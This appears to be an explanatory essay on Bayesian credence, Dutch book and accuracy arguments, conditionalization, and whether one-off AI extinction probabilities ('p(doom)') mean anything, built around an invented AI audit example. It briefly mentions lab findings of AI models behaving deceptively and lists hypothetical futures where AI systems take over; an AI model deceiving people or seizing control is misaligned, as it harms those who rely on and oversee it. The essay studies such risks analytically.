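# Bayesian Probability and Expected Utility in Reasoning About Uncertain AI Outcomes

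## What a Bayesian treatment of AI outcomes consists of

In Bayesian reasoning, a probability measures how strongly a person believes a claim, and a fixed rule determines how evidence changes that probability. Bayesian decision theory adds that a person should choose the act whose possible outcomes have the highest total value when each is weighted by its probability. Doctors can use this reasoning to interpret a screening test, and philosophers of science use it to explain why an eclipse observation in 1919 counted in favour of Einstein's theory of gravity. People who worry about artificial intelligence apply it to harder questions, such as whether a new system has a dangerous flaw that nobody has noticed, or whether AI will cause human extinction. They often call the probability that someone assigns to extinction or a comparable catastrophe that person's "p(doom)", though they don't all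 define the catastrophe the same way.

### Two meanings of "probability"

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt found from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of p(doom) figures, begins with Graunt and emphasizes that anyone with the same records could check his sums. His figure is a probability in the frequency sense, meaning the number of times something happened in a set of cases (the reference class) divided by the number of cases. Taken strictly, this definition gives odd results for rare events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, whose frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair the coin. A coin that is never tossed has no probability of heads.

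A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. It belongs to a particular person with particular evidence, so two people can hold different credences in the same claim without either having made a mistake. A credence also doesn't require repeated trials. The Cosmos Institute reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 10–20%. This figure is a credence, which he did not calculate from a tally of past civilisations.

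An observed frequency can determine a credence. Someone who knows that 3 in 100 systems of a certain kind had a flaw, and nothing else relevant, would ordinarily adopt a credence of 3% that the next one has it too. Most of the difficulty in assigning probabilities to AI outcomes comes from claims for which there is no such count.

### The rules of probability and the release example

In an invented example, a company has finished an AI system and must decide whether to release it. The company's credence that the system has a hidden flaw is 3%. Releasing a flawed system would do 100 units of harm, and releasing a sound one would do none. The company can instead delay and repair the system, which prevents that harm but causes a loss equal to 5 units of harm whether or not there was a flaw. It can also run an audit first, which flags 80% of flawed systems and 10% of sound ones.

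Credences that obey the probability rules meet three conditions. No credence is negative: P(A) ≥ 0. A claim that must be true gets credence 1, so P(A or not-A) = 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that either is true is the sum of their credences: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). It follows that P(not-A) = 1 − P(A), so a company that is 3% confident that its system has a flaw must be 97% confident that it doesn't.

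One more definition covers the probability of A on the supposition that B is true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0.

The company can use these numbers to divide its credence among the four possibilities. For instance, its credence in "flawed and flagged" is 3% × 80% = 2.4%.

| | Audit flags it | Audit does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System is flawed | 2.4% | 0.6% | 3% |
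| System is sound | 9.7% | 87.3% | 97% |
| Total | 12.1% | 87.9% | 100% |

### Changing a credence

The audit then raises a flag. Under the Bayesian rule of conditionalization, the person's new credence in any claim should equal their old credence conditional on what they have just learned, or P_new(A) = P_old(A | E), where E is all of the new evidence. The credence before the evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior.

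The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. First, the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes drops to zero, which empties the table's "does not flag" column. Then the remaining probabilities increase by a common factor until they add up to 1. The factor is the same for both because the flag is present in both cells, so it gives no reason to change their ratio. The remaining cells hold 2.4 and 9.7, so the company's credence in a flaw becomes 2.4/12.1, or about 20%.

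Bayes' theorem gives the same answer by a shorter route. Its most convenient form uses odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. The company's prior odds of a flaw are 3:97. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a test such as the audit, this ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003), which is 80%/10% = 8. The odds therefore go from 3:97 to 24:97, and the probability is again 24/(24 + 97), or about 20%.

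A flag raises the credence in a flaw from 3% to only about 20%, even though the audit catches four flawed systems in five, because sound systems are far more common than flawed ones. Among 1,000 systems like this one, the audit would correctly flag 24 of the 30 flawed ones and wrongly flag 97 of the 970 sound ones, so most flags are false alarms. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 20%/90% and lowers the credence from 3% to about 0.7%, a smaller change in absolute terms.

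The odds form also helps locate disagreements. A colleague who started at 30% and accepts the same audit figures would end at about 77%. She and the company give the flag the same weight, so their remaining disagreement comes entirely from their different starting probabilities. Someone who started at zero would stay there, because zero multiplied by 8, or by any other number, is still zero. The Cosmos Institute attributes a p(doom) of 0% to the investor Marc Andreessen and calls such a figure a logical impossibility. That seems too strong, because the three probability rules permit it. The Bayesian objection is that no evidence to which its holder had assigned a nonzero probability could change it.

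Bayes' theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability, and hardly anyone disputes it. Conditionalization, which is easily confused with the theorem, is a disputed claim about how a reasonable person's opinions should change over time.

### Choosing an act

To get from credences to a decision, the company needs to say how good or bad each outcome would be. These numbers are utilities, and the costs in the example are simply negative utilities. The expected utility of an act is then

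EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state),

where the states are the ways the world might be (here, flawed or sound) and Σ means "add up over all of them". Before any audit, releasing has an expected utility of 0.03 × (−100) + 0.97 × 0 = −3. Delaying costs 5 in either state, so its expected utility is −5. An expected loss of 3 is smaller than a loss of 5, and the rule favours release. No actual release ever costs 3 units, of course. It costs 100 or nothing, and the 3 is an average. After a flag the expected loss from releasing rises to about 20 and delay becomes the better act, which is why the audit may be worth paying for.

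The units are arbitrary because only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter. Multiplying every number by a thousand, or adding 50 to each, leaves the ranking of the acts unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how lotteries can fix these gaps. A person who finds a holiday in Bangkok exactly as desirable as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has placed Bangkok three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Similarly, assigning a loss of 5 to delay and 100 to the harm means that the company would find a certain delay exactly as bad as a 5% risk of the harm. A critic may well reject that comparison, but the disagreement would be about values, not about the audit.

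The formula above also assumes that the choice of act does not influence which state obtains. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* shows how ignoring this assumption leads to error, using the example of a man at a party who has to drive home. He notes that drinking is slightly more pleasant than abstaining whether or not he has an accident, and concludes that he should drink. His mistake is to treat "accident" as a fixed state when drinking makes it more likely. The release example meets the assumption, because the system either has the flaw or doesn't before anyone decides anything. "AI causes a catastrophe" would be a bad choice of state for the same decision, because whether it happens depends partly on what companies release. A single p(doom) therefore cannot go into the formula as it stands, and the decision-maker needs a separate probability for each act.

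### Three commitments

The full Bayesian view therefore has three parts. A person's credences at any one time should obey the probability rules. The person should update those credences by conditionalization when evidence arrives, and should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

One can accept some of these commitments and reject others. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* mentions an "objective" Bayesian (someone who thinks reason puts strong limits on priors) who rejects conditionalization in every form. The third commitment has the most rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but it faces challenges from infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities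 and risk aversion. The company's safety officer could reject only this commitment by agreeing with every probability in the example but refusing to release at 3%, because they think a small chance of a terrible result should count for more than it does in an expected utility calculation.

None of the three accounts for where the 3% came from. The most permissive version of Bayesianism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, allows any set of starting credences that obeys the probability rules, even one that most people would call crazy. Other Bayesians place further requirements on the prior but disagree about which.

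### A standard or a procedure

This treatment can be read as a standard for judging reasoning or as a procedure to carry out, and the difference is large. On the first reading, nobody has to calculate anything. A company that has never heard of Bayes still makes the choices that maximise expected utility if it releases systems like this one when the audit is clean and repairs them when it isn't. *Decision Theory* explicitly takes this view, treating the maximisation of expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. On the second reading, the company should write down the 3%, the 80%, the 10% and the costs, and do the calculation.

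Human limits are a problem whether the Bayesian norms are read as a procedure or as a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways the norms demand too much of people. They require credences exact to any number of decimal places, perfect consistency among all of those credences, and full confidence in every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. People can't follow the norms literally as a procedure, and in practice they work with a few rounded numbers. The norms are easier to defend as a standard. Some Bayesians reply that an ideal can be worth approaching even if nobody reaches it, and others that scientists often begin with a simplified model and remove the simplifications one at a time.

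One risk of the procedure is that people may make up a number just because the formula requires one. The Cosmos Institute complains of firms that assign precise probabilities to unprecedented market scenarios because the spreadsheet has cells to fill, and it thinks p(doom) figures are often like this. The complaint is fair against careless calculation, but it is not an objection to the standard, by which one could also criticise such a firm for using a number that represents nobody's considered belief.

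### Where the parts came from

Thomas Bayes's essay, published in 1763 after his death, already contained the ideas behind the first two commitments. The idea that probabilities and utilities together determine what to prefer is older, and the *Port-Royal Logic* set it out in 1662. In 1926, Frank Ramsey treated probability as a logic of partial belief and sketched how to work out a person's credences and utilities from their preferences alone. In 1937, de Finetti used bets to argue that credences should obey the probability rules. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences among lotteries with known chances in 1944. Leonard Savage dropped the known chances in 1954 and derived probabilities and utilities together, with the full proof that Ramsey had not given. Savage's version is the relevant one for AI because the company does not start with a known chance of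 a flaw.

### Why AI outcomes strain the framework

The release example is an easy case because each of its numbers could be estimated from data. The 3% might come from a record of similar systems, and the audit's 80% and 10% from trials on systems whose condition the auditors already knew. For the largest claims about AI, such records and trials are mostly unavailable.

Precedents are scarce, and it is unclear what would count as one. The Cosmos Institute asks whether extinction by AI belongs with new technologies that went wrong, with catastrophes that struck whole species, or with unprecedented changes in the nature of intelligence. Each grouping suggests a different starting probability.

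Theory does not fill the gap either. Updating on a piece of evidence requires estimating how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true and how probable if it were false. Researchers can get current AI models to behave deceptively in the laboratory, but it is unclear how much more likely that result is in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Early in the COVID pandemic, people could feed hospital admissions into epidemiological models and test those models against actual deaths. The essay argues that no comparable model leads from laboratory findings about AI to a probability of extinction, and this seems right.

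We can check a weather forecaster's 20% forecasts by counting how often it rained on those days. We cannot check a forecast of human extinction this way, because it concerns a single event. Survival would be consistent with a 30% forecast, and after extinction nobody would be left to check it. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that it would be irrational to offer to buy a bet that all human life will end within ten years, however strongly one believed it, so we cannot infer a person's credence in extinction from her willingness to bet on it.

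The Cosmos Institute collects estimates from AI researchers that range from 0% to more than 99%, and concludes that a figure with such a range is about as useful as no figure. It recommends that institutions instead fund several approaches at once, set thresholds for observable harms, and look for cheap, reversible steps. This advice is sensible, but it is less of an alternative to expected utility than the institute suggests. In the release example, delay is the better act whether the credence is 10% or 90%. People who disagree widely about a probability can sometimes agree on what to do, and the expected utility formula shows when they can.

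## Why degrees of belief should follow the probability rules

Frequencies obey the probability rules automatically. If 3 of 100 systems have a flaw, then 97 don't, and the two frequencies add up to 100%. A person's credences can break the rules. She can be 30% confident that AI will cause a particular harm by 2040 and 60% confident that it won't, without noticing that these add up to only 90%. Bayesians think she has made a mistake, and they have tried to show this by appealing to bets, to accuracy and to the structure of plausible reasoning. Each argument needs assumptions that a critic can reject.

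### Bets that guarantee a loss

Frank Ramsey mentioned the betting argument only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces much of the later confusion to that brief remark. Alan Hájek's survey, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the standard version, which treats a person's credence in a claim as her fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone with credence 0.3 would be equally willing to buy or sell that bet at 0.3. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by a person's own credences, that together guarantee her a loss.

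Suppose a person has a credence of 0.3 that a harm will occur and 0.6 that it won't. She will sell a bet that pays 1 if the harm occurs for 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't for 0.6. She collects 0.9 but must pay out 1, because exactly one of the bets will win, so she loses 0.1 whether or not the harm occurs.

| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Sells bet on harm for 0.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
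| Sells bet on no harm for 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If a person's credences in a claim and its negation add up to more than 1, say 0.5 and 0.6, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each for a total of 1.1 and pay back only 1. Breaking the other probability rules also guarantees a loss. A person with a credence of 0.95 in something that must be true will sell a bet on it for 0.95 and then have to pay out 1. A person with a negative credence in a claim will pay someone else to accept a bet on it, even though the bet can never lose that other person money.

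The sure losses that face people who break the rules would be no reason to obey them if people who obeyed them faced sure losses too. Hájek therefore insists that the argument needs a second theorem. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no Dutch book exists against someone whose credences obey the rules. By her own credences, each fair bet has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite collection of them. If every possible result were a loss, the expected gain would be negative.

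### The same bets in reverse

In *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005), Hájek pointed out that the argument so far works equally well in the opposite direction. The person with credences of 0.3 and 0.6 also considers these fair prices for buying the bets. If she buys both, she pays 0.9 and collects 1 for certain. Someone with credences of 0.3 and 0.7 can't make a sure gain from bets at exactly her fair prices. If the danger of a sure loss is a reason to obey the probability rules, the opportunity for a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to break them.

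His repair is to consider every bet that a person regards as fair or better. This is more realistic, since someone who would buy a bet at 0.3 would also buy it at 0.2. An incoherent person (one whose credences break the rules) still faces a sure loss, and a coherent person still doesn't, but now both can make sure gains. Someone with credences of 0.3 in a claim and 0.7 in its negation would pay 0.25 for a bet on the claim and 0.65 for a bet on its negation, so she too would pay 0.9 in total and collect 1 either way. Incoherence therefore exposes people to sure losses without offering any sure gains that coherent people can't get.

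### Whether the bets matter

The repair doesn't explain why anyone should worry about bets that nobody is offering. Most people never meet a bookmaker who wants to exploit their credences, and they could refuse his bets if they did. The prices people accept for bets may also reflect things other than belief. Hájek gives the example of someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home and would sensibly take a gamble at poor odds to get it. Expressing the stakes in utilities would solve this problem, but the usual definition of utilities relies on a theorem like Savage's, which already yields probabilities and makes the bets redundant.

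The argument also assumes that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so placing the first bet makes the second less attractive. One could exclude such cases, but then the argument would no longer cover every violation of the rules. It also assumes that a person would buy or sell a given bet at the same price. A person who will buy a bet on the harm for at most 0.2 and sell it for at least 0.4 can avoid sure losses without having an exact credence, although Adam Elga has argued that she would mishandle certain series of bets.

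Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argued in 2006 that credences and fair betting prices can differ even for someone who thinks clearly. They used the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Suppose she has credence 1/2 in heads and, every time she wakes, buys a bet that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. At a price of b, she gains 1 − b once if it landed heads and loses b twice if it landed tails. She breaks even on average when 1 − b = 2b, so her fair price is 1/3, although her credence is 1/2. Similarly, a customer who thinks an AI disaster is likely might pay very little for insurance against it if the disaster would bankrupt the insurer.

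Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt respond to such worries by treating the bookmaker as a dramatic device. Selling both bets on the harm amounts to promising to pay 1 unit for certain. The person with 0.3 and 0.6 prices this promise at 0.9 as two bets and at 1 as a single bet, so she gives the same promise two different values. This version of the argument needs no bookmaker, but anyone who refuses to add up the values of separate bets can still resist it. David Christensen objects that if someone is more confident in P than in "P or Q", the fault seems to lie in her beliefs rather than in her preferences among bets.

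### The argument from accuracy

James Joyce's 1998 argument evaluates credences by how close they come to the truth, without using bets. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) illustrates the argument with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value, so lower scores are better. If the harm occurs, credences of 0.3 that it will and 0.6 that it won't score (1 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.85.

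| Credence in harm, in no harm | Score if harm occurs | Score if no harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.35, 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.245 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

The pair (0.35, 0.65) is more accurate than (0.3, 0.6) whatever happens, and the person can work this out without knowing anything about AI. Philosophers say the better pair "dominates" the worse one. Keeping one's credences seems irrational when one knows that a particular alternative is closer to the truth in every case.

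Geometry explains why the improvement is 0.005 in both rows. If we plot the two credences on a graph, the coherent pairs form a straight line between (1, 0), the correct answer if the harm occurs, and (0, 1), the correct answer if it doesn't. The point on that line nearest to (0.3, 0.6) is (0.35, 0.65). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to that point reduces the squared distance to each end of the line by 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005. Joyce proved that, for any score that meets his conditions, every incoherent set of credences over finitely many claims has a rival that scores better in every case. Under the Brier score, no rival dominates a coherent set, because a coherent person expects every alternative to score worse than her own credences, and she couldn't expect that of an alternative that was better in every case.

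### What the argument assumes about scoring

This dominance argument fails if we add up the plain distances instead of squaring them first. The pair (0.3, 0.6) then scores 1.3 if the harm occurs and 0.7 if it doesn't, and so does (0.35, 0.65). No pair of credences can dominate another under this measure, because each pair's two scores add up to 2.

Joyce excludes plain distance by requiring that the average of two different, equally inaccurate sets of credences be more accurate than either. He defends this requirement with the slogan that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that the slogan supports only the weaker condition that the average be no less accurate, and that the theorem fails without the stronger one. A better reason to distrust plain distance is that it rewards exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 30% would get her best expected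 score by reporting 0%. But this reason assumes that 30% is a sensible credence to have, which a critic need not accept.

The argument also requires that only accuracy makes credences good or bad. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson questioned this in 2012. Suppose the person has excellent evidence that the chance of the harm is 0.3. The natural correction is to keep 0.3 and raise the other credence to 0.7, but the table shows this pair scoring worse than (0.3, 0.6) if the harm occurs. Every pair that dominates (0.3, 0.6) changes the 0.3, so she can become more accurate in every case only by departing from her evidence.

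Defenders reply that respect for evidence follows from pursuing accuracy, and Richard Pettigrew has given an accuracy argument for matching one's credences to known chances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Meacham worries that the accuracy arguments rely on decision rules that may conflict. The defence is therefore unfinished. Nobody in this dispute recommends keeping the credences of 0.3 and 0.6, and the disagreement is about whether dominance explains what is wrong with them.

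### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox asked what properties any numerical measure of plausibility must have. He assumed that the plausibility of a claim, given some information, is a single real number, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible A is and how plausible B is given A. In the release example, the plausibility of "flawed and flagged" should depend only on how plausible a flaw is and how plausible a flag is if there is a flaw.

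Let F be the function that combines the two numbers. The plausibility of a three-part claim, such as "flawed, flagged and repairable", should be the same whether we combine the first two parts first or the last two, so F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)). Cox showed that if F is also smooth and increasing, we can rescale the plausibilities so that F is multiplication. With the assumption about "not A", a further rescaling makes the plausibilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Any measure that meets these conditions is therefore probability on a different scale, as odds are.

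Cox's theorem doesn't by itself rule out credences of 0.3 and 0.6, because they might be probabilities on an unusual scale. Raising both to the power 0.86 gives about 0.355 and 0.645, which add up to 1.

The original proof also has a gap. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a measure on a finite set of possibilities that meets Cox's stated conditions but can't be rescaled into a probability. With few possibilities, the equation for F has to hold for only a few numbers, too few to force multiplication. Jeff Paris had given a rigorous proof in 1994, but it also assumes that the plausibilities of different claims come arbitrarily close to every value in the range. Defenders can say that a general method of reasoning must be able to handle new claims, including claims about coins with any bias. That seems reasonable for a general method, but it is harder to demand of a company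 whose opinions concern only the four cells of its audit table.

Other critics reject the assumption about negation. In Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, a person can deliberately assign 0.3 to the harm and 0.6 to its absence, and leave 0.1 uncommitted because her evidence doesn't bear on the matter. Cox rules this out by assumption, so his theorem gives her no reason to change her mind.

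### Why update by conditionalization

The arguments so far concern credences at a single time, so someone could accept them all and still ignore the audit. The company's credence in a flaw conditional on a flag is 2.4/12.1, or 0.198. Suppose it plans to raise its credence in a flaw to 0.5 after a flag. David Lewis showed how a bookmaker can profit from any plan to adopt a credence that differs from the conditional one.

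Before the audit, the company sells the bookmaker a bet for 0.198 that pays 1 if the system is flawed. If no flag appears, the bet is cancelled and the company refunds the price. If a flag appears, the company regards 0.5 as the fair price of the same bet and buys it back, losing 0.302 whether or not the system is flawed. To make the company lose even without a flag, the bookmaker also sells it, before the audit, a bet that pays 0.302 if a flag appears. The company's credence in a flag is 0.121, so the fair price of this second bet is about 0.037. If a flag appears, the payout cancels the loss of 0.302, and the company is left worse off by the 0.037 it paid for the second bet. If no flag appears, it loses the same 0.037. Skyrms proved that someone who plans to conditionalize is safe from such a scheme.

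Christensen compares a person's earlier and later selves to a husband and wife who have different credences. A bookmaker could exploit the couple by betting with each of them, but this doesn't make either of them irrational, and he sees no more reason to demand that the two selves agree. The comparison is persuasive against the claim that opinions must never change in other ways. It is less persuasive against the betting argument when applied to a plan, because the company has its conditional credence of 0.198 and its intention to move to 0.5 at the same time, before the audit starts. The betting argument is therefore more convincing about which plan to make than about whether to stick to it later.

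Another worry is that arguments from bets across time can also support implausible principles. Bas van Fraassen used such bets to argue for Reflection, the principle that a person's credence now, on the supposition that she will have a certain credence later, should equal that later credence. But someone who expects a dishonest salesman to talk her into believing that a product is safe should surely not believe it in advance. Hájek reports that many philosophers who accept conditionalization find Reflection implausible.

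Hilary Greaves and David Wallace defended conditionalization in 2006 by appealing to expected accuracy. Before the audit, the company can work out how inaccurate it expects each plan to be. If it adopts credence q in a flaw after a flag, the flagged cases contribute

0.024 × (1 − q)² + 0.097 × q²

to its expected Brier score for that claim. This comes to 0.0303 for a jump to 0.5 and 0.0227 for staying at 0.03. The lowest value, 0.0192, is at q = 0.198, the credence that conditionalization recommends. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) lists a practical counterpart from 1976, due to Brown, on which a person who will face a decision after learning something should expect to choose best if she conditionalizes. It also lists an argument by Rachael Briggs and Pettigrew that does without expectations. If a person's planned updates violate conditionalization, some alternative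 combination of priors and posteriors is certain to be more accurate overall.

In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) identifies an assumption that the standard arguments share. They consider only plans that fix one new set of credences for each possible piece of evidence. A company that might end up at 15% or 25% after a flag, depending on its staff's mood, has no such plan. Pettigrew finds that whether one can drop the assumption depends on the exact version of conditionalization. In the calculation above, at least, this company also does worse than one that always moves to 0.198, provided the mood is unrelated to the flaw.

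Conditionalization also requires the company to become certain of its evidence. If the audit report is smudged and the company is only 90% sure that it records a flag, the company can use Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, which averages its credences given a flag and given no flag, weighted by the probability of each. This gives 0.9 × 0.198 + 0.1 × 0.007, or about 18%. There is also a betting argument for Jeffrey's rule, but that argument needs some further assumptions.

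### Two general objections

Anna Mahtani, in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, argues that neither bets nor accuracy can justify any principle of rationality. A Dutch book guarantees a loss, and her objection concerns which situations that guarantee must cover. One natural answer is every possible world. George Orwell was Eric Blair, and on a standard view about names there is no possible world in which Orwell existed and was somebody else. A reader who is 90% sure that they were the same man would therefore sell for 0.9 a bet that pays 1 in every possible world. This opens her to a Dutch book, although she is only unsure about a pen-name. If we instead count only the worlds in which the person has her actual credences, then anyone uncertain about her own credences is also open to a Dutch book.

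Mahtani considers how a defender could respond to this variety of readings. If people are irrational whenever they face a sure loss on at least one reading, then nearly everyone is irrational, because on one reading only the actual world counts, and anyone who isn't omniscient can lose there. If people are irrational only when they face a sure loss on every reading, then nobody is. The defender could give "irrational" a separate meaning for each reading, but the word would then mean very little. If she instead picks the reading on which only people who already seem irrational face a sure loss, she assumes what she wanted to prove.

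This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to derive the probability rules without any assumptions, but less so for someone who already agrees that believing both a claim and its negation is a mistake, and who wonders whether partial beliefs have to meet a similar standard. She already accepts logic as the test of what is possible, and by that test the person whose degrees of belief are 0.3 and 0.6 is certain to lose. Mahtani's objection matters more where people disagree about what counts as a logical or necessary truth.

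The choice of reading also affects technical claims about AI. A company that is 70% confident in an unproved theorem about its audit is open to a Dutch book if the theorem follows from logic alone. Real people can't be certain of every logical truth, and Hájek describes this kind of rationality as an ideal for agents who know them all.

Moving only part of the way towards coherence can still help. Someone who moves halfway from (0.3, 0.6) to (0.35, 0.65) has credences of 0.325 and 0.625. Her Brier score improves from 0.85 to about 0.846 if the harm occurs and from 0.25 to about 0.246 if it does not, and her sure loss to a bookmaker halves. However, not every step towards coherence improves her score in both cases. Raising only the second credence, to 0.65, also halves the sure loss but worsens her score from 0.85 to about 0.91 if the harm occurs.

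### What coherence leaves open

The arguments give people who accept their assumptions a reason to make their credences consistent, and checking for consistency can expose errors in forecasts about AI. Someone who assigns 10% to human extinction from AI this century can't consistently assign 8% to "extinction or a comparable catastrophe from AI this century", because the first outcome is one way for the second to happen. She has to change at least one of these numbers, though the probability rules don't determine which.

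The Dutch book and accuracy arguments also don't favour any particular coherent forecast. Credences of 0.01 in a catastrophe and 0.99 in its absence are coherent, and so are 0.9 and 0.1. A bookmaker could buy a bet on the catastrophe from the first forecaster for 0.01, sell it to the second for 0.9, and keep 0.89 whatever happened. He would profit from their disagreement, but he has no Dutch book against either of them alone, and neither forecaster's credences dominate the other's under the Brier score. Someone who picked 0.9 at random and set her other credence to 0.1 would pass the same tests as someone who had studied the question for years.

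## Whether a one-off AI outcome can be given a probability

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he added, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A credence like this can be coherent and still be useless for predicting what will happen. Critics doubt that anyone can give a sensible probability to an event that can happen only once and has no close precedent. Their doubts are hard to assess without knowing exactly which event Hubinger meant, and within days reporters and bloggers had changed its description in several ways.

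### Stating the claim

To give a probability that other people can use, a forecaster has to specify the event, the deadline, any conditions, and who will judge whether the event has happened. Hubinger's event is AI causing the death of every human, and his deadline, read literally, is September 2036. He attached no conditions, so his figure should already allow for the chance that companies slow down or governments step in. The ">" makes the figure a lower bound, so his credence could be 11% or 60%.

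Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post accurately but then paraphrased it as a more than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The Irish Times also gave the date as 2030. The mistake may have started with Jacob Coxon, a colleague whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes Coxon as writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no number. Hubinger agreed with him and gave a number for the next decade, and it would be easy to attach Hubinger's number to Coxon's date.

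The change of date makes a large difference. If we assume that Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% and that the risk is the same every year, the chance of extinction by the start of 2030 is only about 3.4%. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance by then would, on the same assumption of constant risk, give about 27% by September 2036. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* reports that Hubinger also said the risk from present models is low, so his own figure for 2030 may be even lower.

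In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) dropped the ">" and added that the figure applied "without proper safeguards". The added condition makes the figure a conditional probability. Someone who assigns a 10% chance to extinction without safeguards, no chance to extinction with them, and a 50% chance to the safeguards being in place has an overall credence of 5% in extinction.

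People also mean different events by "doom". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some use it for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Loss of control, often called disempowerment, need not involve any deaths. The table shows which of three common claims would be true in each of four invented futures.

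| What happens by the deadline | Everyone dies | At least 10% of humanity dies | Humans lose control to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to design a virus that kills a billion | No | Yes | No |
| People use AI to design a virus that kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI systems take over and harm nobody | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems take over and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Extinction can't be more probable than the death of at least 10% of humanity, because it is the narrower claim, but disempowerment could be more or less probable than either. The Irish Times cites a study in which superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) gave a 2.1% probability to an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity this century, but only 0.38% to extinction.

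Even an outcome such as "everyone dies" can need a definition. In Liron Shapira's debate *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcaster Prakash Narayanan gave "literally zero" probability to doom by 2050 and 5% to a future in which every human body has been discarded for a silicon one. These estimates are consistent only if people whose minds continue in silicon do not count as dead. Someone who counts them as dead could share all his expectations and report a 5% chance of doom.

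In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and separately forecasts how long it will then take for AI to actually do half of those jobs. People could still disagree about whether an AI that nobody has hired could do a job, so a forecasting contest would need a judge or a test.

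Even when the claim is clear, people can still object that its probability is meaningless, that it is meaningful but unreliable, or that a government has no right to act on it. An argument for one of these objections doesn't necessarily support the others.

### Whether the number means anything

Although Vaden Masrani works on Bayesian methods in machine learning, he rejects credences of this kind in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people make guesses and try to refute them. Masrani criticizes a passage by the philosopher Toby Ord, who starts from what he takes to be the experts' view, that there is roughly a one in two chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within the century. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert and that the chance is 0.00001%, which would leave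 neither man with a reason to change his mind. Masrani accepts probabilities that data or simulations constrain, but he thinks that the rest only report feelings and that people offer them in place of arguments.

Masrani also denies that a single event has an objective probability. We can measure a coin's tendency to land heads by tossing it repeatedly, but the next ten years will happen only once. A good forecasting record doesn't change his mind. Of the 37 predictions that Alexander gave an 80% chance in 2019, 31 came true. Masrani accepts this as evidence that we can trust Alexander when he says he is confident, but not as evidence about the future, because he thinks a pub quiz could have shown the same thing.

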